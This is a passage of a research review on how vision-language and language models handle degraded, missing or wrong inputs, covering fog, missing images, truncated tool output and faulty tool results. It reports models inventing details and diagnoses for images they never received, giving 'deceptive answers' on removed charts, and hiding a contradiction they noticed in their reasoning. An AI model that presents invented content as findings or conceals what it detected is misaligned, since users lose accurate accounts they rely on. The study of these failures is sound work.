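Quantization barely changed the small model's accuracy but made its internal confidence a much worse warning. A developer who checks only accuracy after compressing a model would miss this. The larger model's internal confidence was the best warning, even though that model was also compressed. Its stated confidence was a weak warning, and was close to guessing in all the low-light conditions.

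Ferdous also tested whether internal confidence could be used to decide when a model should answer. He set a confidence threshold at which each model would answer questions about 90% of the clean photographs, then kept it for the damaged ones. In the darkest photographs, the larger model answered only 39% of the questions and got all of those right. Because this was only about 39 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 9%. The compressed small model did worse in severe glare, where it answered 65% of the questions and got 12% of all the questions wrong.

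On the darkest photographs, the uncompressed 2-billion-parameter model scored 22% in the first study and 60% in the second, and Ferdous does not explain the difference. The exact low-light figures therefore deserve little weight, but accuracy fell sharply in both studies.

High AUROC scores for internal confidence may not carry over to other tasks either. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions without answer options. The model was right 55.6% of the time, but its internal confidence was almost always about 0.999, so the score is useless as a warning even on undamaged pictures.

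### Models that predict their own losses

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested whether models can predict how much image damage will lower their accuracy. Before each model answered, they showed it three example questions with pictures at a given level of damage and asked what percentage of 100 such questions it would get right. They then compared the predicted loss of accuracy with the real one. They tested 27 open and six proprietary models on pictures damaged by lower resolution, blur, compression, noise or grey patches, but not fog.

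Many models overestimated how much the damage would reduce their accuracy. Of the 25 open models tested on blur, 24 predicted a fall of at least ten percentage points, and 23 predicted too large a fall. With grey patches, 18 of 25 overestimated the fall. In the worst cases, the models often predicted zero correct answers, but their real accuracy fell only to the level of guessing on multiple-choice questions. A prediction of zero may therefore be a fair estimate of how little the model can see, even if it is too low as a prediction of the model's score.

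Adding objects to an image makes them harder to count without blurring the picture. The same 27 models all underestimated how much their counting accuracy would fall as the number of objects grew. Most predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three.

In every condition, for nearly every open model, the average loss of the other models was a better predictor of the model's loss than the model's own prediction. A developer would therefore learn more about a model's loss from measured results for similar models than from asking the model to predict it.

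### How the findings fit together

Ferdous measured whether right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones, but the blind spot concerns average confidence. A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. In the fog experiment, the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-2B's internal confidence was 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 m, 0.89 at 15.6 m and 0.53 at 1.95 m. In thin fog, internal confidence was as good a warning of wrong answers as in Ferdous's milder conditions.

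When nothing is visible, every answer is a guess, so no signal can rank right answers above wrong ones and an AUROC near 0.5 is unavoidable. A useful monitor would report low confidence for every answer, and the four confident models did not. Ferdous's larger model still got 80% of the darkest photographs right, so those photographs contained usable information. Its success on them does not show that its confidence would fall on a photograph that contained none.

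Vankadaru and DuTell's findings suggest why confidence stays high. When they blurred pictures, models more often gave the answer they would have been likely to give without the picture. In several models, the strongest blur reduced the share of answers that matched the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points. A model with a strong bias toward one answer can give it a high probability without any visual evidence. This explanation is tentative because the study measured which answers the models gave, not how confident they were.

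The self-predictions seem harder to reconcile with the fog results because all four confident models took part in both studies. Only one of the 25 models did not predict a clear loss of accuracy under blur, so at least three of these four must have predicted one. Yet they kept giving confident answers in fog. The different questions probably explain this. Kim and Moon asked how well the model would do on pictures like the ones shown, which draws attention to the pictures' condition, as does the option "the image is too unclear". A request to name an object and rate the answer doesn't draw attention to it, and the models then seem to make little use of the information they have about the damage.

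### How far the small-model results carry

In tests, larger commercial models also tended to answer unless the prompt invited them not to. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, made college-level science questions unanswerable, for example by masking, blurring or severely darkening the picture. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of these questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1.2%. When the prompt also asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5, the rates rose to 39% and 27%. The models abstained when evidence was absent but tried to work out an answer from what remained when it was degraded.

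*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested models on simulated videos in which a wall hid the outcome of a physical event or the recording stopped too early. GPT-5 Pro abstained on 24% of the questions about hidden outcomes and 0.4% of those about videos that stopped early, compared with 11% and 6.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then told the models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient. Across all unanswerable questions, including some that were themselves faulty, abstention rose from 18% to 64% for GPT-5 Pro and from 30% to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed, and they wrongly abstained on fewer than 5% of them.

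A model that fails to abstain may therefore still contain the information it needs to do so. Pramono and colleagues tested this by training a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. It separated answerable videos from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of up to 0.91.

Like the small models, the newer commercial models GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon relied less on the picture as Vankadaru and DuTell added blur or noise. However, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their losses from blur, compression, noise and grey patches much better than the open models did, and almost as well as the average of the other models did.

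The tendency to answer by default and the strong effect of the prompt thus carry over to larger models. The critical visibility of 12 to 16 m probably does not, because the small models received pictures of at most 448 by 448 pixels, and a larger model given a sharper picture may see further. It is less clear whether the best models would still state high confidence in dense fog. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) found three commercial models that are now old, including GPT-4 Vision, overconfident in most experiments on damaged pictures, and their confidence estimates got worse as the damage grew. In the fog experiment, Qwen3-VL-4B lowered its stated confidence to 61% at a visibility of 1.95 m, while the 2-billion-parameter version stayed at 90%, but two models are too few to establish an effect of size.

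Users of commercial models often cannot fall back on internal confidence. Only two of the six proprietary models that Kim and Moon tested return the probabilities needed to calculate it.

Fauzan and Surya suggest checking visibility before an image reaches the model, and Ferdous recommends a similar check for low light, but neither tested one. Methods for estimating visibility from cars already exist, and the fog law shows how to use such an estimate. In the experiment, accuracy had fallen halfway to chance when visibility roughly equalled the typical depth of the scene, and was close to normal when visibility was about 4.5 times that depth. A system could therefore withhold questions about objects too far away for the current visibility, without relying on the model's confidence.

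## Models that describe images they never received

Sometimes a vision-language model receives no image at all, for example because an upload fails or a program loses the file and passes on only the user's question. This should be the easiest degradation to detect, because a request without an image always differs from a request with one, whereas glare can make an occupied road look exactly like an empty one.

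Models often answer questions about a missing image as if it were there. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls such an answer a mirage if it describes visual details without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. The paper distinguishes this from hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input it did receive.

### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, ten in each of 20 categories ranging from brain scans and skin lesions to handwriting, circuit diagrams and satellite views. They sent models the questions without any images. GPT-5 judged every reply and counted it as a mirage unless it mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The frontier models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages in more than 60% of their replies on average.

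The invented details were often precise. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. Asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Developers often instruct models to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When no image was provided, the instruction raised the mirage rate to between 90% and 100% for most models, possibly because it implies that visual evidence exists.

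The exact rates depend on the judge. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used human labels to check a judge that had the same instructions but ran on a smaller model. It caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the replies it flagged were mirages. Many of the replies concerned a wrong image, and the judge could not distinguish an accurate description of that image from an invention. False flags are probably less common in Phantom-0, because it contains no images and every visual detail is therefore invented.

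### Invented diagnoses

To find out what the models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each. They told the model that an image was attached, but attached none. The most common results included "normal" and no diagnosis, but diseases together outnumbered them. The model often named heart attack, melanoma and other cancers, all of which call for urgent follow-up.

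Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this tilt comes from the training data, since people tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy. The prompt may also contribute, because a person who asks for a diagnosis of "my" scan usually had a reason to get scanned. Guessing that such a person has a disease is not absurd, but the model presents the guess as a finding from the image. The opposite error can also do harm. On Phantom-0, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality in a chest X-ray that did not exist, which could falsely reassure a patient whose upload had failed.

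### What accuracy without images measures

Models can also answer many test questions correctly without the images. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Across four frontier models and six benchmarks, the average mirage score was 70–80%. This score does not correct for guessing. One benchmark consists of yes/no questions about radiology images, which random guessing would answer correctly half the time. If a model scored 70% with the images, random guessing would give a mirage score of 50/70, or 71%.

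Asadi and colleagues also write that, in every case, a model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro contradict this on two benchmarks. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, the model answered 32% correctly without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 percentage points.

A model can get a high mirage score even if it noticed that the image was missing, because the multiple-choice prompts told models they had to select an answer. Phantom-0 is a better test of whether models notice, because its questions were open-ended and the models were free to point out that there was no image.

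Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it outperformed every frontier model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the wording of the questions contains enough clues to answer many of them, at least after training on 100,000 similar ones. It has no bearing on whether models notice a missing image, because this model cannot process images.

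The researchers then told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On one that covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 and better in five. They infer that a model told to guess reasons cautiously from the obvious clues, while one that assumes it has an image also uses hidden patterns in the benchmark. Some of those patterns may come from benchmark questions in its training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which supports this explanation. However, the instruction to guess also asked for written reasons, which could have changed the answers, and the researchers ran the comparison on only one model.

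Asadi and colleagues propose to clean a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions in three benchmarks. The method also removes questions that models guess correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The wording of these questions had led all three models to a wrong answer, so GPT-5.1 may have kept relying on the wording even with the images.

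### Driving questions with a black picture

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested a similar situation, in which the model receives a blank image. They used their benchmark, DriveBench, to ask 12 models about street scenes, such as how another vehicle is moving or what the car should do next. The benchmark has 17 settings: clean images, 15 kinds of corruption (such as fog, water on the lens and data errors), and fully black images.

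Another language model graded the answers. GPT-4o's driving plans scored 75.8 out of 100 with clean images and 73.2 with black ones. Because the grader also rewarded good explanations, accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a firmer measure. These are the results for questions about how an object is moving, which had three options:

| Model | Correct, clean images | Correct, black images |
|---|---|---|
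| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the seven models did about as well with black pictures as with clean ones. The questions stated which camera had recorded the object and where it appeared in the frame, and a model can guess the direction of travel from those details. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Going ahead" whatever the corrupted pictures showed. The last two models in the table scored below the 33% expected from guessing. A model would get no credit for declining to answer, so these two may have scored low partly because they noticed the pictures were black and declined.

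Fog, dirt and the other corruptions sharply reduced the accuracy of human participants but hardly changed that of most models. The results with black pictures suggest that some models were barely using even the uncorrupted images, so a developer might mistake their stable accuracy for robustness.

Many models could still identify the damage when Xie and colleagues asked about it directly. The smaller Qwen2-VL named the type of weather corruption correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 57% of the time. The models seldom mentioned the damage unless asked. When the driving question referred to the corruption, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 4 to 14 percentage points for 14 of the 15 corruption types. Models also became more hesitant, and some replied that they could not determine the answer. They may have been reacting more to the wording of the question than to the picture, much as the models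 in the fog experiment abstained when an option mentioned an unclear image.

### Reading mirages from a model's internal activity

If a model ignores a picture that is present, its answer may look the same as one based on the picture. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether the model's internal activity differs. They define mirage behaviour as giving an answer that appears to rest on an image even when the image is absent. To label an answer given with the image, they put the same question to the model without it:

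- The answer counted as mirage-like if both replies reached the same conclusion in similar words.
- It counted as non-mirage-like if the reply without the image expressed uncertainty or stated that the question needed the image.
- They treated other cases as ambiguous and did not use them for training.

The labels are approximate. If a model correctly reads an X-ray as normal but would also have guessed "normal" without seeing it, its answer may count as mirage-like.

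The researchers also rephrased each question four times and kept pairs in which only one version led to a mirage. Both versions had the same image and meaning, so a small change in wording can determine whether a model notices that an image is missing.

A simple linear classifier was trained on the models' internal activity to distinguish answers given with the image from mirages, in which a model describes an image it never received. Across three benchmarks, its accuracy was 72% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 61% for one with 32 billion, where chance is 50%. A classifier that used only the text of the answers reached 65% and 52%. The internal activity therefore contains some information about mirages that the text does not, but too little for a dependable monitor.

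A second classifier used the change in the model's internal activity when the image was removed, and it was much more accurate, at 92% and 77%. However, it requires a second run without the image, and the labels depend on the reply in that run. In the non-mirage cases, that reply expresses uncertainty or asks for the image, so the classifier may largely be detecting this. A developer who had already done the second run could read the reply instead of using the classifier.

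Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect there are two kinds of mirage. The model may answer from the wording of the question alone, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. Rewriting test questions to remove clues would address only the first kind. They have not tested this hypothesis by altering the models' internal activity.

Reading the model's internal activity before it answers would be more useful, because the system could still ask for a better picture. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* and found that activity at the image's position in the input best predicted whether the model would recognise the subject.

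### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues explain mathematically why ordinary training does little to prevent mirages. Training penalises a model according to the probability it gave to the correct answer: the lower the probability, the larger the penalty. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. The best model that ignores images has an average penalty of *H*(*A*|*Q*), the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. The best model that uses them has a penalty of *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*). The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

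*I*(*A*;*V*|*Q*) = *H*(*A*|*Q*) − *H*(*A*|*Q*,*V*)

Suppose 90% of the questions of some type have the answer "yes" and the image always determines the answer. A model that ignores images then has an average training penalty of only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. The more predictable the answers are, the less a model gains from using the image. Standard training data also contain no examples with missing images, so the penalty doesn't depend on how the model responds to one.

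Developers can train models on requests whose images are missing. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company removed images from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested the model on questions about charts, with all the charts removed. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 9% of the time, compared with 87% for its predecessor o3.

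GPT-5 still produced mirages on Phantom-0. The two tests used different questions, judges and possibly reasoning settings, so their results need not conflict. But it is also possible that training on one kind of missing input helps less with others. Ahmed and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on different sets of examples and measured how often it produced mirages:

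| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
| Valid images only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Valid, blank and both kinds of wrong image | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

Here a wrong image from the same field might be another patient's chest X-ray. Further training on valid images alone made the model much worse. Adding blank images to the training solved the problem for blank images but left it almost unchanged for wrong ones. Training on the full set of examples worked best, but the model then declined more than a fifth of the valid images.

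Ahmed and colleagues applied a fuller version of this training to ten open models, some of them several times with different random starting points. Across blank and wrong images, it cut the mirage rate from 45–88% to 3–18%. The false alarm rate varied widely, and in one run the model declined 44% of the valid images. The training also taught the model in the table's last row to decline more valid images as the researchers blurred them, from 22% to 75%, without using any deliberately blurred examples.

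As of early December 2026, no published test of missing images appears to cover models released since the middle of the year. Ahmed and colleagues published in October but tested older open models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, June 2026) reported mirage rates of 57% to 75% for 14 models. Earlier trends are not enough to predict the rates for newer models. Within the Qwen2.5-VL family, the rate was 45% for the smallest model tested and 28% for the largest, but Asadi and colleagues found that some newer models had higher rates than their predecessors.

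### Checking for the attachment in software

The models that Asadi and colleagues tested acknowledged a missing image more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than when a program called them directly. The researchers infer that the companies have added safeguards to the interfaces. But writing "Number of attachments: 1" in the question raised the mirage rate back to a similar level, so the safeguards seem to depend on what is written about attachments.

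Ordinary program code can count the attached files, and the wording of the prompt can't change the count. Asadi and colleagues did not test such a check, but a radiology program that rejects every request without an image file would prevent the model from inventing the missing scan. In a general-purpose assistant, the code must also determine whether a question needs an image. "What phase is the moon in?" could refer to a photograph or to tonight's sky, so a strict rule would flag some questions that need no image, and a lenient one would miss some failed uploads.

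Counting files would not have caught the black images in DriveBench, because a file was present each time. Code can catch them by measuring whether brightness varies across the image, but neither check would catch a sharp image of the wrong subject.

Miah used a separate image network to catch wrong images by measuring how well a picture matches the question. This reduced the mirage rate to 7.5%, but the method correctly sorted only 83.5% of the inputs into related, unrelated, and blank or noisy. Ahmed and colleagues tested a similar filter on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and compared it with a model they had trained. Both had mirage rates of about 6%. The filter rejected 26% of the valid images, and the trained model rejected 29%. The trained model answered 45% of the valid questions correctly, compared with 38% for the filter, but the original model without a filter answered 55% correctly.

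Asadi and colleagues describe another approach from a companion study of heart images. The software compares a model's answer with the answers it gives when the question is rephrased and when the image is removed. If removing the image changes nothing, the answer probably did not depend on it. The combined system produced no mirages and kept its diagnostic accuracy, but it had to run the models several times per question. Comparing answers with and without the image cannot by itself detect that the model received another patient's scan, since the wrong scan may change the answer as much as the right one would. A hospital's software could detect this error by comparing the patient number and date stored with the scan to those in the request.

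## Language models given damaged text, documents or audio

Damaged text usually still looks like text. A scanner may turn "30 days" into "3O days", a program may drop the end of a long file, and a search tool may return a passage about the wrong company. Language models can often answer correctly anyway, but they seldom mention the damage unless prompted to look for it.

### Silent repair

A language model learns to predict words from the surrounding text, which also lets it fill gaps and correct misspellings. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested five open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on damaged prompts. They deleted words, replaced them with filler words, scrambled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy fell as the damage grew, and deletion and replacement reduced it most. A small network trained only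 on undamaged number sequences could still continue many damaged ones correctly, so the ability to repair damage doesn't require practice on damaged text.

A language model's fluent answer can hide damage to the text it was given. In a hypothetical contract, payment is due "within 3O days", with a letter O in place of the zero. A model asked about the deadline will probably answer "30 days" and be right. If the scan had lost the number, leaving "within days", the model might still answer "30 days", because that is a common term in contracts. The wording of the answer would not show that the number came from other documents instead of this one.

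*Common Corpus* (2025) reports that OCRonos, a language model that corrects scanning errors, generally stays faithful to the source but can act as a "synthetic rewriting tool" on badly damaged pages.

A model's internal activity contains information about the damage. Garg and Beck trained a simple classifier on it, which separated damaged prompts from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. Predicting which damaged prompts the model would get wrong was harder, with an average AUROC of 0.78. Flagging the 10% of prompts with the highest predicted risk would catch 16% to 33% of the failures, compared with 10% for flagging prompts at random. An alarm for any damage would catch more failures, but it would also go off for every prompt the model repaired successfully.

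Software outside the model can also look for damaged words. The detector in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) flags words that are rare, improbable in context or split into unusually many pieces when the model reads them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of damaged words it found with the share of its flags that were correct, was 0.77 to 0.81. Such a detector would probably miss a scanning error that turns "30 days" into "80 days", because both are ordinary text.

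Some files that look perfect on screen produce damaged text. A PDF page can contain a picture of the page and a separate text layer for programs to read. If the layer's encoding is broken, a program may extract neat table rows full of wrong characters, according to *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026). The agents' instructions in that study therefore require them to first run a small program that sends pages with a bad text layer to be read as pictures. Current models may not catch such errors themselves. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 never questioned wrong text extracted from office files, even when a total was a thousand times too large.

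### Missing and truncated text

Missing text is harder to notice than garbled text because the words that remain are correct. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models checking flawed chains of reasoning found 100% of the contradictions but only 28.4% of the omissions. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models struggle to list the lines missing from a document even when they have the complete version. A model given only the shortened version has nothing to compare it with.

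*Beyond Facts* (2025) tested models on tasks with some of the required material left out. In one task, models had to judge how well a response used an article to answer a query, but the prompt contained no query. They tended to judge how well the response summarised the article instead of pointing out the omission. In another task, where the article was missing, they sometimes invented one, and in some cases said it was hypothetical.

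Text can also go missing between a tool and the model. An agent's harness is the program code that runs its tool calls and passes the results back to the model. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examined a harness that cut off any result longer than a fixed length. The agent searched records of a computer's activity for the cause of a fault. Over 720 runs, the harness cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, although the largest prompt filled less than 6% of the space available to the model. The results listed their fields in a fixed order, so the harness kept removing the same ones. In the cut results, one list reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%.

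In a controlled test, the agent found the cause in 14 of 15 runs with complete tool results and in all 15 with truncated ones. The faulty process was the busiest in the records, so the agent could identify it from other results. With truncated results, though, it made 28% more tool calls and ran 32 computations per run instead of 18. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed that 40% of the tool results were incomplete. Sehgal and colleagues also replayed a fault that the agent could not identify from other results. The agent found that fault in three of six runs with complete results and in none of five with truncated ones, but these are too few runs to rule out chance.

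A notice that text is missing reveals a fault that a model might otherwise not detect. *TurnCost* (2026) examined coding agents whose software marked where it had shortened a tool's output. The agents narrowed their next query 76.9% of the time when the marker included advice, such as narrowing the search, and in 44.0% of 50 cases when it did not.

Software that cuts a text can always record that it has done so. *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?* (2026) tested a flag that marks every document longer than the model's input limit. The flag catches every cut, but only a third of the flagged requests had lost the passage that decided the answer, a share that depends on the test's mix of documents. The paper recommends rereading flagged documents with a larger input limit instead of rejecting them.

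### What models report when asked to check

No published experiment appears to compare how often a model mentions garbled or truncated text unprompted with how often it does so when told to check. The closest comparisons involve errors of meaning. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) gave models programming tasks based on faulty premises. One model pointed out 23% of the faults unprompted and 81% when told to check for errors. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed research papers that contained 145 verified errors. They detected 12.1% with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when told to verify the contents.

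The programming model could recognise most of the faults but usually didn't report them without an instruction. The reviewing models missed more than three quarters of the errors even with an instruction, so a better prompt would not have been enough. Both results are detection rates, so they don't measure how often an instruction to check causes false alarms. Scrambled letters may also be easier to spot than a faulty premise.

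A model may detect a problem without reporting it to the user. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a model whose written reasoning returned repeatedly to two contradictory conditions in a question, with phrases such as "Wait, let me check again". Its final answer was a number based on one of the conditions and did not mention the contradiction, so a user who saw only the answer could not have known that the model had chosen between the two conditions.

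### Wrong documents and blurred pictures

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's prompt. The search can return irrelevant or false passages, which are well formed and give no error signal. *NOVA* (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters and found that their stated confidence was about the same whether or not false passages accompanied the correct one. Irrelevant passages tended to raise the models' stated confidence, so it was a poor warning of bad search results.

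Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, combined false documents with blurred pictures. They asked four open vision-language models 2,000 questions about photographs, such as the colour of a bus. Each prompt included a document with the correct answer, and some also included up to 20 others that differed only in naming a wrong answer. These are the shares of correct answers, with the last column calculated from the interaction that the paper reports:

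| Model | Clear picture, correct document | Blurred picture, correct document | Clear picture, 20 false documents added | Blurred picture, 20 false documents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 93% | 97% | 49% | about 10% |
| Qwen2-VL | 94% | 97% | 37% | about 7% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 94% | 95% | 28% | about 5% |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 93% | 95% | 20% | about 6% |

Heavy blur alone did no harm because the models could take the answer from the document. False documents lowered InternVL3's accuracy by 44 percentage points when the picture was clear and by about 87 when it was blurred. The model could sometimes use a clear picture to identify the right document, but with a blurred one its accuracy was not far above the 4.8% expected from picking one of the 21 documents at random. The picture and the document had each served as a backup for the other, so a test that damaged only the picture would have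 shown no problem.

Blur can also make a model follow false text when the picture still contains useful evidence. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, gave Qwen3-VL-8B pictures with descriptions that contradicted them. As they blurred the pictures, the share of answers that matched the picture fell from 47% to 3%, and the share that matched the text rose from 42% to 85%. With the most blurred pictures and no text, the model still answered 65% of the questions correctly. The model had good reason to rely less on a blurred picture, but no evidence that the text was any more reliable.

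Basavaraj and Chandel tested a simple check in which a model answers each question with and without the documents and abstains if the answers differ. With this check, InternVL3 answered 53% of the questions when given 20 false documents and a clear picture, and got 85% of those right. When the document was correct and the picture heavily blurred, the check made the models abstain on about half of the questions, nearly all of which they would have answered correctly. Different answers show that the sources conflict, but a system needs other evidence to determine which one is unreliable.

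### Text, picture and audio damaged together

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested audio in *Modality Fault Lines*. They collected 273 multiple-choice questions, each with text, audio, and a picture or video, and gave them to 14 models. They damaged the inputs in 14 ways at four levels of severity, but kept the question and answer options the same. Human checkers removed pictures and recordings that could no longer be interpreted.

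At the highest severity, dropping or shuffling words lowered accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models. Typing and scanning errors lowered it by 6.5 points. Distorting the audio lowered accuracy by less than one point, while muting parts of the recording lowered it by 7.5. Accuracy fell by only 5.7 points when the audio was left out altogether, so a partly muted recording was slightly worse than none. The true loss from muting may be larger, because the checkers had removed more than half of the most heavily muted recordings and the remaining questions were probably easier.

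On questions whose original answer was still correct, the worst combination of damaged text, picture and audio lowered the models' scores by 15.5 points and human participants' scores by only 4.6. The damaged material therefore still contained evidence that the models failed to use.

Kang and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence as low, medium or high, and reported two measures for four of them. Expected calibration error is again the average gap between confidence and accuracy, here with the three confidence levels as bins. The overconfident-error rate is the share of wrong answers that the model gave with high confidence. These are the averages for the four models:

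| Damage | Calibration error (percentage points) | Wrong answers given with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 17% |
| Some words dropped | 7.2 | 21% |
| Some words dropped, heavy noise in the picture | 8.7 | 27% |
| Worst combination of text, picture and audio | 10.5 | 32% |

The models also made more errors when all three inputs were damaged, so high-confidence wrong answers rose from about 4% to about 10% of all answers.

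Both measures rose in all four models, so the direction of the change is fairly convincing, but the exact figures are less certain. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, made only about 43 errors on the undamaged questions, about five of them with high confidence. The calibration error also depends on the percentage assigned to each confidence word. Human checkers judged that the original answer no longer held for about 15% of the questions in the worst combination, so some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable.

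The models almost never declined to answer. When two or three inputs were damaged, no model explicitly refused more than six of the 273 questions. The prompt asked for one of the listed options, which probably discouraged refusals.

Unlike Basavaraj and Chandel, Kang and colleagues found that combined damage usually lowered accuracy by less than the sum of the separate drops. This can happen when a question depends on several inputs at once, because losing any one of them is enough to spoil the answer. But when many words were dropped, adding heavy noise to the picture raised the accuracy of all four models tested by 2 to 5 points, which is hard to explain. Noise in a picture cannot restore missing words, so the separate and combined tests may not be fully comparable.

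Mild damage to text sometimes hurt performance more than heavy damage. When the picture was very noisy, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower with a few words missing than with many. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) also reports that performance does not fall steadily as stray spaces break up more of the words in a document. One possible explanation is that models rely on lightly damaged text as if it were intact and turn to other evidence only when the damage is obvious. Kang and colleagues caution that their results do not establish the cause.

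## Agents whose tools return wrong results

An agent uses each tool result in the steps that follow, so a wrong result that raises no error, such as last month's price or half of a table, can end up in a payment or a report. Researchers study this by fault injection, in which a layer of code between the agent and its tools replaces chosen results with error messages or wrong values. They know what each tool should have returned, so they can tell whether the agent went wrong.

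### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) drew attention to what they called silent tool errors. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator's result. Every result was wrong, with a changed digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong result and made up a justification, and most scored far lower than they had without a calculator.

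A short warning that the tool could be wrong helped the weaker models most. When GPT-3.5 reasoned step by step, the warning raised its accuracy from 46% to 81%, while GPT-4's rose from 86% to 89%. In a second test, the models only had to accept or reject results, half of which were correct. GPT-4 judged 92% of them correctly without any warning. Warnings made the smaller models reject many correct results, so part of their apparent vigilance was just more false alarms.

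These conditions were favourable because each model had a single result to judge and could do much of the arithmetic itself. An agent in the middle of a long task usually has neither advantage.

### How often agents notice a fault

Kraishan tested agents on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, and one reasoning model and one ordinary model from each of DeepSeek and Qwen. In each of the 1,920 trials, the software injected either no fault or one of four. Three were loud faults, namely a timeout, a missing tool, and an error suggesting that a parameter had been renamed. The fourth was silent and changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Each fault occurred once, and later calls worked normally.

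Another language model then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and classified whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault. Its classifications matched Kraishan's in 86% of the 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand.

| Condition | Trials analysed | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 379 | 91.6% |
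| Missing tool | 273 | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | 284 | 91.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% |
| No fault | 306 | 26.8% |

The three loud faults call for different responses, but agents noticed them at almost the same rate, 91.3% overall. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message. Timeouts and wrong values occurred at the same typical step, so timing does not explain why agents noticed wrong values less often.

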